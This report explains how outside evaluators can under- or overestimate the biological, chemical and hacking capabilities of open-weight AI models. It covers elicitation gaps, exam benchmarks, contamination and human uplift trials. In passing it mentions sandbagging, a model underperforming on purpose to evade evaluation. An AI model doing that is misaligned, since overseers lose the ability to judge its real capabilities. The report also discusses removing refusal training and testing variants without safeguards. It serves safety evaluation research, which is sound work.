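# Why outside evaluators may under- or overestimate the dangerous capabilities of open-weight AI models

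## How an outside test of an open-weight model can err

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model replies to a user's text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, and customers can use those models only through an app or a paid interface. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

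The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists benefits of openness, such as private hosting and safety research that needs the weights. It also states that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, withdraw the model or repair its safeguards (the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm).

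*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, but went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, is open-weight, and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If someone had found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could have taken down only its own copy.

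Most published findings about the danger of open-weight models come from outside evaluators, people or organizations that did not develop the model they test. Besides UK AISI, they include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology; METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can finish on their own; SecureBio, which tests models for knowledge and skills relevant to biological weapons; and many academic groups. They look for dangerous capabilities (abilities that could help cause severe harm), mainly in biology, chemistry and hacking.

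### What a score bounds

The same weights can score very differently depending on how the tester runs them. A better prompt helps, and so may a larger token budget, which lets the model read and write more text in one attempt. On long tasks, scores also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory so that it can act as an agent. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the search for a model's best performance. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved results as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute would have. Even a simple prompt can make a difference. The testers for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from Z.ai that asks only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure, and mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without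 it.

So a model has no single level of capability. It has a level for a given task in the hands of a given actor, and actors differ, as UK AISI points out, in technical skill, in knowledge of the subject and in computing power. Write S(A) for all the setups that actor A could reach, and score(M, T, s) for the average score of model M on task T under setup s. Then:

capability(M, T, A) = the maximum of score(M, T, s) over all s in S(A)

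An evaluator tests a model with one setup or a handful. If an actor could use the same setup, the evaluator's score is a lower bound on the best score that actor could get from the model on that task. The difference between the evaluator's score and the actor's best score is called the elicitation gap. Suppose an evaluator gets 40% after a day's work, and a criminal group with a month and a better scaffold could get 55%. The gap is 15 percentage points, and the evaluator has no direct way to measure it.

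*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this argument to developers, whose tests measure only the capabilities brought out by their prompts, scaffold and budget for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The argument applies at least as strongly to outside evaluators. When METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, its staff spent about one workday per model on elicitation, less than they had spent on some earlier models, and warned that other scaffolds might do much better. They added that their setup was not robust to sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Academic papers often omit the details readers need to judge such limitations. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic publications in five applied fields, a capability claim without its elicitation details is really a claim about a testing configuration.

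An outside test can also overstate danger. Its score is a lower bound on how well the model can do the test task, but the model may do worse against a real target. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack. This one has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) infers that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. However, the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a path to the goal, so completing it does not show that Kimi K3 could successfully attack a well-defended target such as a bank.

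The same problem is worse in biology, because the harmful act happens in a laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts of a 2025 trial and found that the models had often given the novices wrong advice. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a preprint on the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real risk.

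The bound also fails if the evaluator used skills or resources that the actor lacks. Suppose the evaluator again gets 40%, but an amateur who can only type questions into a chat window gets 25%. The published figure is then 15 points too high for the amateur. Money is often a smaller obstacle than skill or access. UK AISI put the cost of one full-length range run with GLM-5.2 at about $46. But its specialists knew how to build the agent and give it the right tools, and the range supplied the initial access to the network. An amateur would have to find both the skill and the access.

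### Absolute and relative estimates

Evaluators publish two kinds of estimate that are easy to confuse. An absolute estimate describes what a model can do, such as attack a particular network or answer particular virology questions. A relative estimate compares it with other models, usually as a number of months behind the best closed ones. UK AISI and CAISI give both for Kimi K3. Its full completion of the range is an absolute finding. In relative terms, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. UK AISI had earlier placed GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the general lead of closed models at around 4 months.

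Weak elicitation pushes an absolute estimate down. What it does to a relative estimate depends on which side it hit. Imagine a test on which the best closed model scores 40 in January and each month's new closed model scores 4 points more, so 48 in March and 56 in May. An open-weight model comes out in July, and its true best score is 48. It matches the March model and is 4 months behind. Now let poor testing cost some of the models 8 points:

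| Tested 8 points below their best | Open model's measured score | Closed model with the same measured score | Apparent lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | March | 4 months |
| Open model only | 40 | January | 6 months |
| Closed models only | 48 | May | 2 months |
| All models | 40 | March | 4 months |

The error in the lag is the difference between the two models' shortfalls divided by the monthly rate of progress. If closed models were gaining 8 points a month, the same 8-point shortfall would shift the lag by only one month. Equal shortfalls cancel out, which is a good reason to trust a comparison more than either score in it, but both scores are still too low. If 45 points were the danger line, the tester in the last row would get the lag exactly right and still wrongly report that the open model was below the line.

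Comparisons between models rarely underestimate both sides equally. UK AISI says that its own setup probably underestimates open models slightly, which would make their lag behind closed models look too long. Refusals can have the opposite effect, so CAISI ran the closed American models with their outer filters switched off. But it left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models, and if these lowered the closed models' scores more than GLM-5.2's, the open model will look closer than it is. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave its own gpt-oss extra training that imitated an attacker's and compared it with rival open models that had no such training. Any gain from that training would exaggerate gpt-oss's lead over models already in circulation.

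All of these errors are biases, meaning that they push every run in the same direction. The usual error bars describe only sampling noise, the scatter that comes from a limited number of tasks and attempts. METR estimated that DeepSeek-R1-0528 had an even chance of finishing software tasks that take a person about 31 minutes, with an interval from 13 to 64 minutes. More tasks would narrow that interval but would not correct for a poor scaffold, which would be just as poor on the new tasks.

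Kimi K3's result shows how large the noise can be. The model completed the range in one of ten attempts, so it is certainly capable of doing so, but its success rate is still very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. The rate matters to an attacker who can try again. At a true rate of 10%, ten independent attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success.

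Sometimes nobody can tell whether a model's score differs between two tests by chance or because the setup changed. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The assessment of Kimi K3 a few weeks later lists a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. Either chance or an altered setting could explain a difference of that size.

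### What developers have, and what the weights give in return

A developer knows how it trained the model and which settings suit it, keeps versions without safeguards, and has the computing power to repeat a test many times. Outside evaluators get what the developer chooses to share. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can often only send text and read replies, with little technical information and a few days to work in. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce both underestimates and overestimates, since testers with more time and context would miss fewer capabilities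 and could rerun a test when a result looked suspiciously high.

A developer that cooperates can give outside evaluators more than the released model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model that OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. All were built on the same underlying model. One had the full safeguards customers would get, and another had its biological filters switched off. A third, "railfree" variant, which OpenAI never released, had no filters and no trained tendency to refuse biological requests. OpenAI also suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, while SecureBio kept control of the methods. SecureBio had 15 weekdays, from the start of access on October 26 to the delivery of its final report to OpenAI on November 13.

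These variants let SecureBio separate what the model could do from what it was willing to do. On a test where an agent must get past the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders, the railfree variant scored 69.8%, while every variant with full safeguards refused the task. An early variant without filters refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models without filters had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" score of about 61% on virology questions excludes those the model declined to answer, so it reflects the model's ability more than the help an ordinary user would get.

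An evaluator who has only the safeguarded version can mistake a refusal for an inability. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the railfree variant of that model set a record on the screening task, which the version meant for launch refused outright. SecureBio therefore asks developers for copies without filters or safety training. As long as a closed model's safeguards hold, its railfree score overstates what a customer can get from it. For an open-weight model, the score would be much nearer to what an attacker can get, since anyone with the weights can switch off outside filters and, as UK AISI notes, can often reverse refusal training easily.

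Nobody sends evaluators who download a model a version without safeguards or advice on how to elicit its capabilities. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran it on rented servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. It did not test a version with the trained-in safeguards removed. Evaluators with fewer machines depend on other companies to run the model for them. METR relied on outside hosting, which was so unreliable for one Qwen model that METR had difficulty running it with a larger token budget.

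Having the weights gives outside evaluators access that closed developers seldom offer. They can inspect the model's internal calculations, fine-tune it, and read the exact probability of each possible answer, which makes their estimates less noisy. They have no deadline after release, and others can repeat their tests because the downloaded copy doesn't change. Closed systems can change during testing. SecureBio saw refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rise by almost 30% during three months of work on its refusal benchmark. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, a download provides the deepest model access but very little information about the model, and they doubt that one kind of access can replace another.

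Evaluators can modify open-weight models before testing them, but often don't. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no tests of what the model can do after modification. Outsiders could run such tests, but they need staff, computing power and suitable training data.

Outside evaluators need a way to notice their own mistakes. CAISI checked its installation of GLM-5.2 by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. The match is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence about how well CAISI elicited its hacking ability, because success at hacking depends on a scaffold and a long series of actions, and Z.ai had published no hacking scores to compare with.

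## Question-and-answer tests and benchmark contamination

The cheapest way to test a model for dangerous knowledge is to give it a fixed list of questions, known as a benchmark, and count the right answers. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so benchmarks ask about related knowledge instead. Evaluators then have to judge what a high score on these harmless questions implies about the model's ability to answer harmful ones.

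### What the exams ask

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Experts wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking at a cost of more than $200,000. They chose topics that lead up to, relate to or form part of hazardous work, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The biology part now in use has 1,273 questions with four options each, and the chemistry part has 408.

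Open models score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 83.2% for Qwen3-Coder and 78.1% for Code World Model, a coding model from Meta.

But someone who knows no biology can do much better than 25%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They also gave three language models the four options without the question. The models got between 50% and 55% right. All three picked the correct answer on 405 questions, 32% of the exam, compared with about 20 expected from blind guessing. One of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP came out, so it had probably never seen the answers and was choosing from the options alone.

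A small model that O'Brien and colleagues trained themselves scored 53% on the whole biology part, with 73% on those 405 questions and 43% on the other 868. As a measure of knowledge, the overall figure was therefore about ten points too high. The 405 questions still test some knowledge, because a model can use what it knows to reject options that are false biology. A version of the same model whose training data lacked most of the relevant biology got only 49% on them, which would be odd if a model could find the answers from the wording alone.

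SecureBio's exams are much harder to pass by guessing. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets the point only if it marks every true statement and no false one. A random selection is right about one time in 15 with four statements, and about one time in a thousand with ten. This rule can also understate what a model knows. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 53% of six-statement questions right. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) use the same format. World-Class Biology (WCB) requires written answers, which graders compare with an expert's rubric.

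Protocol troubleshooting tests a skill closer to what someone working in a laboratory would need. The evaluator puts a mistake in a step-by-step laboratory procedure and asks the model to explain the bad result. The model answers in its own words, so it can't find the answer by eliminating options.

### From exam scores to a risk rating

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on all four SecureBio exams for 13 open-weight models. Reflection AI built one of them, Beam, and was an outside evaluator for the other twelve, which include Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran each exam three times per model, using only questions without images.

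| Exam | Questions | Human reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| WCB | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| VCT | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

On HPCT, even the weakest model, at 48.3%, scored far above the human reference. The human figures are rough, though. On HPCT and MBCT, for instance, the experts answered different sets of questions matched to their fields, and the reference is set somewhat above their median. The ranking of the models is also rough, because with 100 questions, the choice of questions alone gives Beam's 61% a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the next four models scored within a point of it. Running the exam three times does not reduce this margin, because the questions stay the same.

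Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited". It reasoned that Beam's abilities fall within the range of existing open models, so releasing it adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. It also cited refusals, tests of Beam as an agent and a small trial with human novices. The exam scores support a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available, but they don't show that the absolute risk is low. All 13 models could be dangerous, and each would still be within the range of the other 12. OpenAI warned in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a series of releases could make open models dangerous without any single release being a clear jump.

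Evaluators can just as easily overestimate the danger. On BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, Beam refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk requests. Only Muse Glimmer refused more. gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%, and none of the others refused more than 35.9%. Most of these models therefore beat virologists on an exam and answer most of the dangerous questions, but these results do not establish that the models would give an attacker real help.

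This conclusion combines two measurements that don't overlap. The exams measure whether answers are correct but leave out the most hazardous questions. BioTIER includes hazardous questions, but its graders record only whether the model answered, not whether the answer was right. CAISI's biology safeguards test likewise measures compliance and detail, not accuracy. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026) makes the general point that confident nonsense gives no uplift, meaning it doesn't help a person do more than they could without the model. A model that knows ordinary virology well probably knows some dangerous virology too, but that is an inference. It is a further inference that correct text would lead to a working experiment, and only trials with people can test that.

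Refusals also lower exam scores. On WCB, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and excluding those attempts raises its score from 37.9% to 39.8%. On the other three exams, Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers and did not record them separately. Since attackers can remove refusals, these scores slightly underestimate what attackers could get from the models, especially those that refuse often. Formatting errors can also lower scores. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the grading program would have treated their answers as missing if Reflection AI had not corrected for it.

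Beam's score of 62.4% on the chemistry part of WMDP, where the 13 models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, warrants the same caution. Reflection AI took the score as a sign of limited ability, but obtained it by checking which of the letters A to D the model assigned the highest probability, without letting it reason first. This is a weak way to elicit the ability of a model trained to reason at length.

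### Leaked answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It makes a model look more capable than it is. Let c be the share of the exam that leaked, and p the model's true success rate. If the model gets every leaked question right and the leaked questions are otherwise typical, then:

observed score = c + (1 − c)p

With p = 50% and c = 20%, the model scores 60%, ten points too high. The inflation is c(1 − p), so it shrinks as the model improves. At p = 90% the same leak adds only two points.

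Solving for p gives (observed − c)/(1 − c), which shows how large a leak would have to be to overturn a finding. If Beam's true rate on VCT were no better than the experts' 21.1%, about 39% of the questions would have to have leaked to produce its score of 52%. The equivalent share is about 43% on HPCT, 28% on WCB and 23% on MBCT. Those are large leaks, so contamination is fairly unlikely to overturn the finding that open models beat the human reference. It could much more easily change the rankings. When p is around 50%, every two points of leaked share add one point to the score, and a leak of 6% to one model would be enough to change the order near the top of HPCT. A rating based on marginal risk depends on these comparisons between models. If the training data of Beam's rivals contained some of the questions and Beam's did not, Beam would pose more marginal risk than its rank suggests.

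Large leaks do happen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The study gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same exam, with the correct answers, though none of that text was in the prompt. The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, the options and the reference answer exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing.

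By that standard, 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a graduate-level science exam, had leaked into Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, along with 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The probe found no leaked GPQA-Main questions in the base models from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. Contamination therefore varies widely between open models, and a single correction would be wrong for most of them. The count is also a minimum, since a model may have learned from questions it cannot recite.

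*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculates each score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 exams falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moves it from first to last of the four models. The recalculated scores are far too low as estimates of ability, because they assume that the model would have failed every leaked question if it had not leaked. In the example above, where the true rate is 50%, the recalculated score would be 40%.

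On GSM8K, ERNIE's score drops from 91.2% to 17.2% of the whole exam when its correct answers to leaked questions are not counted. Only 19.9% of the questions were not on the leaked list, so the model got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. The proven leak may therefore have raised the total by only about five points. The 86% could be inflated as well, if the model had seen some of those questions but could not recite them. Either way, the size of a leak is a poor guide to the size of the inflation unless p is known.

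A developer can also raise a score without any leak by training towards the test, which means training on similar questions or tuning the model to the answer format. The model may gain some real skill this way, but that skill may not carry over to slightly different problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared 89 programming tasks with versions whose requirements or starting code had been changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Narrow training may explain these drops, but the changed tasks may also be harder.

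Better evidence of a leak comes from a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without mentioning vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its response included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. Its responses included what looked like hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 varied tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. Agents can also find the answers during the test itself, which is a separate problem.

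An exam is saturated once the best models score close to the maximum, which can happen even if they have never seen the questions. A much stronger model then gets almost the same mark as a good one, so the exam shows only a minimum level of ability for the top models. Dangerous-knowledge exams can stop being useful before they are saturated. Models score only 48–61% on the HPCT, but all of them already exceed the human reference, so the exam can no longer support a claim that a new model knows less than an expert.

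### Why open models look closer on public exams

If leaked questions inflate open models' scores, those models should do worse on unpublished tests. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models were about 4–6 months behind the best closed models on the nine public benchmarks and about 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones.

The method sets score thresholds on each exam, usually every five percentage points. For each threshold, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The analysis used about 110 such pairs. In both groups of exams, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

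The analysts acknowledge several weaknesses. Few exams cover every important model, so each threshold required a judgement about whether the recorded model was plausibly the first to pass it. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the analysts overruled some of them. Some of the older scores come from the models' developers. Several "private" exams are only partly private, and the known exposure favours closed models because OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Luck also helps determine which model passes a threshold first, so an exam that tests more closed models than open ones gives closed models an advantage. Both effects would make open models' lag on private exams look too long.

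Poor hosting could also make open models lag further behind on private exams than on public ones, as contamination would seem to. People who run private exams don't want to send their questions to a developer in China, so they often run the open models on other companies' servers. If those servers run the model slightly wrong, its score falls. The questions on a public exam aren't secret, so evaluators have less reason to avoid the developer's own service.

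A rough calculation shows how much contamination would be needed to explain the contrast. Suppose closed models gain 4 points a month on some exam. An open model would then need 16 extra points to hide a four-month lag. If it could answer 50% of the questions without having seen them, 32% of the exam would have to have leaked to it and none to the closed models. ERNIE's GPQA leak is about that size, but contamination doesn't explain the contrast for the other three base models, which had no detected GPQA leak.

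The public and private exams also differ in content. The public group includes older tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, while the private group includes FrontierMath, the ARC-AGI puzzles and METR's long software tasks. Open models may just be weaker at unfamiliar problems and long tasks. The choice of exams can change the measured gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) puts Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind the American frontier on one popular index, which is weighted heavily towards agent tasks and short coding problems. On another index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each exam, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, by a preliminary estimate.

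A cleaner comparison uses two halves of the same exam, one published and one kept private. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests whether models can use software tools, has 500 tasks in each half. Open models scored 3.8 points higher on the public half on average, but Anthropic's models scored 4.8 points higher, Google's 5.2 and OpenAI's 8.4. Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse on the public half. The two halves may not be equally hard, but that would affect all the developers alike, and the closed models gained more. *GIM* (2026), an exam that combines several kinds of reasoning, found almost the same ability on both halves for 47 model configurations, with a correlation of about 0.97.

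Neither exam is about weapons, and a new exam has had little time to leak. But the effect of exposure should be clearest in these comparisons, and they show no sign that open models benefit from it more than closed ones. The difference in subject matter, along with some effect from hosting and luck, is therefore a better explanation than exposure for much of the contrast between the 17 benchmarks. Leaks probably affect a few models a great deal and the rest only a little.

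### GPQA Diamond and PortBench

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same contrast. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The PortBench score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

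Most of CAISI's results outside PortBench point away from the explanation that GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions, although CAISI stresses that PortBench is uncontaminated when it disputes Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 codes about as well as the newest Opus models. The last column of the table below compares odds, the ratio of successes to failures, because a gap in percentage points shrinks near 100% even when one model is much better. A value of 2 means that Opus 4.8 had twice GLM-5.2's odds of success. The figures are approximate because some of these exams give partial credit.

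| Exam | Published? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Odds, Opus 4.8 relative to GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 0.9 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74.5% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 2.2 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 2.2 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% | 2.3 |
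| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% | 1.4 |

The gap between the models is the same on both software exams, although one is public and the other, PortBench, is not. The gap is similar on ExploitBench, which is also public. If leaked answers had generally narrowed the gap on public exams, it should be smaller on the two public exams than on PortBench.

Results from Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, support the saturation explanation. It beat Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, about the margin by which Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2, but by only two points on GPQA Diamond. Two closed models from the same developer therefore show nearly the same pattern, and a leak to only one of them is an unlikely cause. GPQA Diamond scores are already so close to the maximum that a stronger model can gain little.

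Saturation doesn't fully explain the results, because GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond. FrontierScience, which is further from saturation, suggests that Opus 4.8 is only a little better than GLM-5.2 in science. If the ratio of 1.3 held on GPQA Diamond too, GLM-5.2 would have scored about 88%, three points below its actual score. A leak of roughly a quarter of the questions could have added those three points, but so could chance, since each score has a standard error of 2 points. By this estimate, contamination accounts for perhaps three points at most, and possibly none, of the roughly 19-point contrast between the two exams.

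DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4% on GPQA Diamond and 43.8% on PortBench, similar to GLM-5.2. The probe for leaks found no complete GPQA-Main questions in the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. This is only indirect evidence about V4 Pro, because the two models may have had different training data and later training could have introduced a leak.

A tie on a nearly saturated benchmark is weak evidence that two models have equally dangerous capabilities. GLM-5.2 ties with Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but scores clearly lower on unsaturated hacking tests, so an evaluator who relied on GPQA Diamond would overestimate its hacking ability.

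### Questions that nobody has published

OpenAI designed an exam called TroubleshootingBench to keep answers from leaking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down laboratory procedures that they had carried out themselves and that were not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. They wrote three short-answer questions about each procedure, each describing an experiment that gave a bad result because someone performed a step incorrectly. Many of the errors involve physical technique, such as how to break up tissue, that written instructions often leave out.

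The exam has no answer options to eliminate, and a model that has memorized the internet will not have memorized these procedures. The exam was also far from saturated in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss stayed below the expert standard even after extra training that imitated an attacker's.

This takes a lot of skilled labour. The scientists submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52 after other experts had checked them. Twelve more PhDs, each with at least a year of laboratory experience, then sat the exam, and OpenAI set the human standard at the 80th percentile of their scores. They and the models answered the same 52 questions, one per procedure. OpenAI gives no price, but the cost per question must be far above WMDP's $50. A government institute or a well-funded non-profit could do the same, but few academic groups could, and they would have to do it again if the questions leaked.

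A score of 50% on only 52 questions has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, more than the ten points that a 20% leak would add. Switching from a large public test to a small secret one can therefore replace a bias with a random error that is just as large.

Keeping the questions secret does not prevent training towards the test either. To make gpt-oss more dangerous, OpenAI had its o3 model insert errors into laboratory procedures from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. TroubleshootingBench tests a similar skill, though none of its questions leaked. The extra training cannot be the only reason for gpt-oss's lead on this exam, because the original gpt-oss also did significantly better than DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the other biology exams, at least one of those rivals came close to the original gpt-oss or matched it. The difference could be due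 to questions from those other exams leaking into the rivals' training data, or to TroubleshootingBench happening to suit the model of the company that wrote it.

The same paper shows how easily public exam questions can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI trained its dangerous version of gpt-oss on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and the biology part of GPQA. That was reasonable, since an attacker could do the same, but it means neither exam is a valid test of that version. An outside evaluator who downloads another developer's model usually has no list of its training data to check for exam questions. Using an unpublished exam avoids this problem, and evaluators can keep the questions private by running an open-weight model on their own machines. To test a closed model, they normally have to send every question to the developer's servers.

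## Trials that measure help to real people

Researchers have to test people to find out whether a model's correct answers help anyone. In an uplift trial, they recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups attempt the same task with internet access, but only one may also use language models. Graders score the results without knowing which group each came from, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

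Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody can measure, such as motivation. Blind grading keeps graders from favouring the group they expect to do better. But participants always know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try.

Researchers can express uplift as a difference or a ratio. If 10% of the internet group and 20% of the model group succeed, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. Some researchers report the ratio of the odds instead, which here is 2.25.

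### How a trial can miss a real effect

Suppose a model really does double the success rate from 10% to 20%, and a trial has 50 people in each group. A typical result would be 5 successes without the model and 10 with it. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.071, or 7.1 points

The 95% confidence interval is 10 points plus or minus 1.96 times 7.1, so it runs from −4 to 24. Because it includes zero, the researchers would report no statistically significant uplift, even though the model doubled the number of successes. Larger groups narrow the interval (the figures are approximate):

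| People per group | Typical successes | 95% interval for the difference | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 and 10 | −4 to 24 points | 29% |
| 100 | 10 and 20 | 0 to 20 points | 52% |
| 200 | 20 and 40 | 3 to 17 points | 81% |

"No significant uplift" can mean that the model is useless or that the trial was too small. The top of the confidence interval is more informative because it is roughly the largest effect consistent with the data. A trial with 50 people per group could not rule out a rise of 24 points.

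### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices in a physical laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

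Staff gave the participants goals and safety training but no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Of the 153 participants, 77 could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the usual safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. Couriers shuffled the two groups' samples before staff measured them.

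| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Cell culture, cloning and virus production together | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

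The last row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance. Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with models and five without. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The interval is so wide that models might have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

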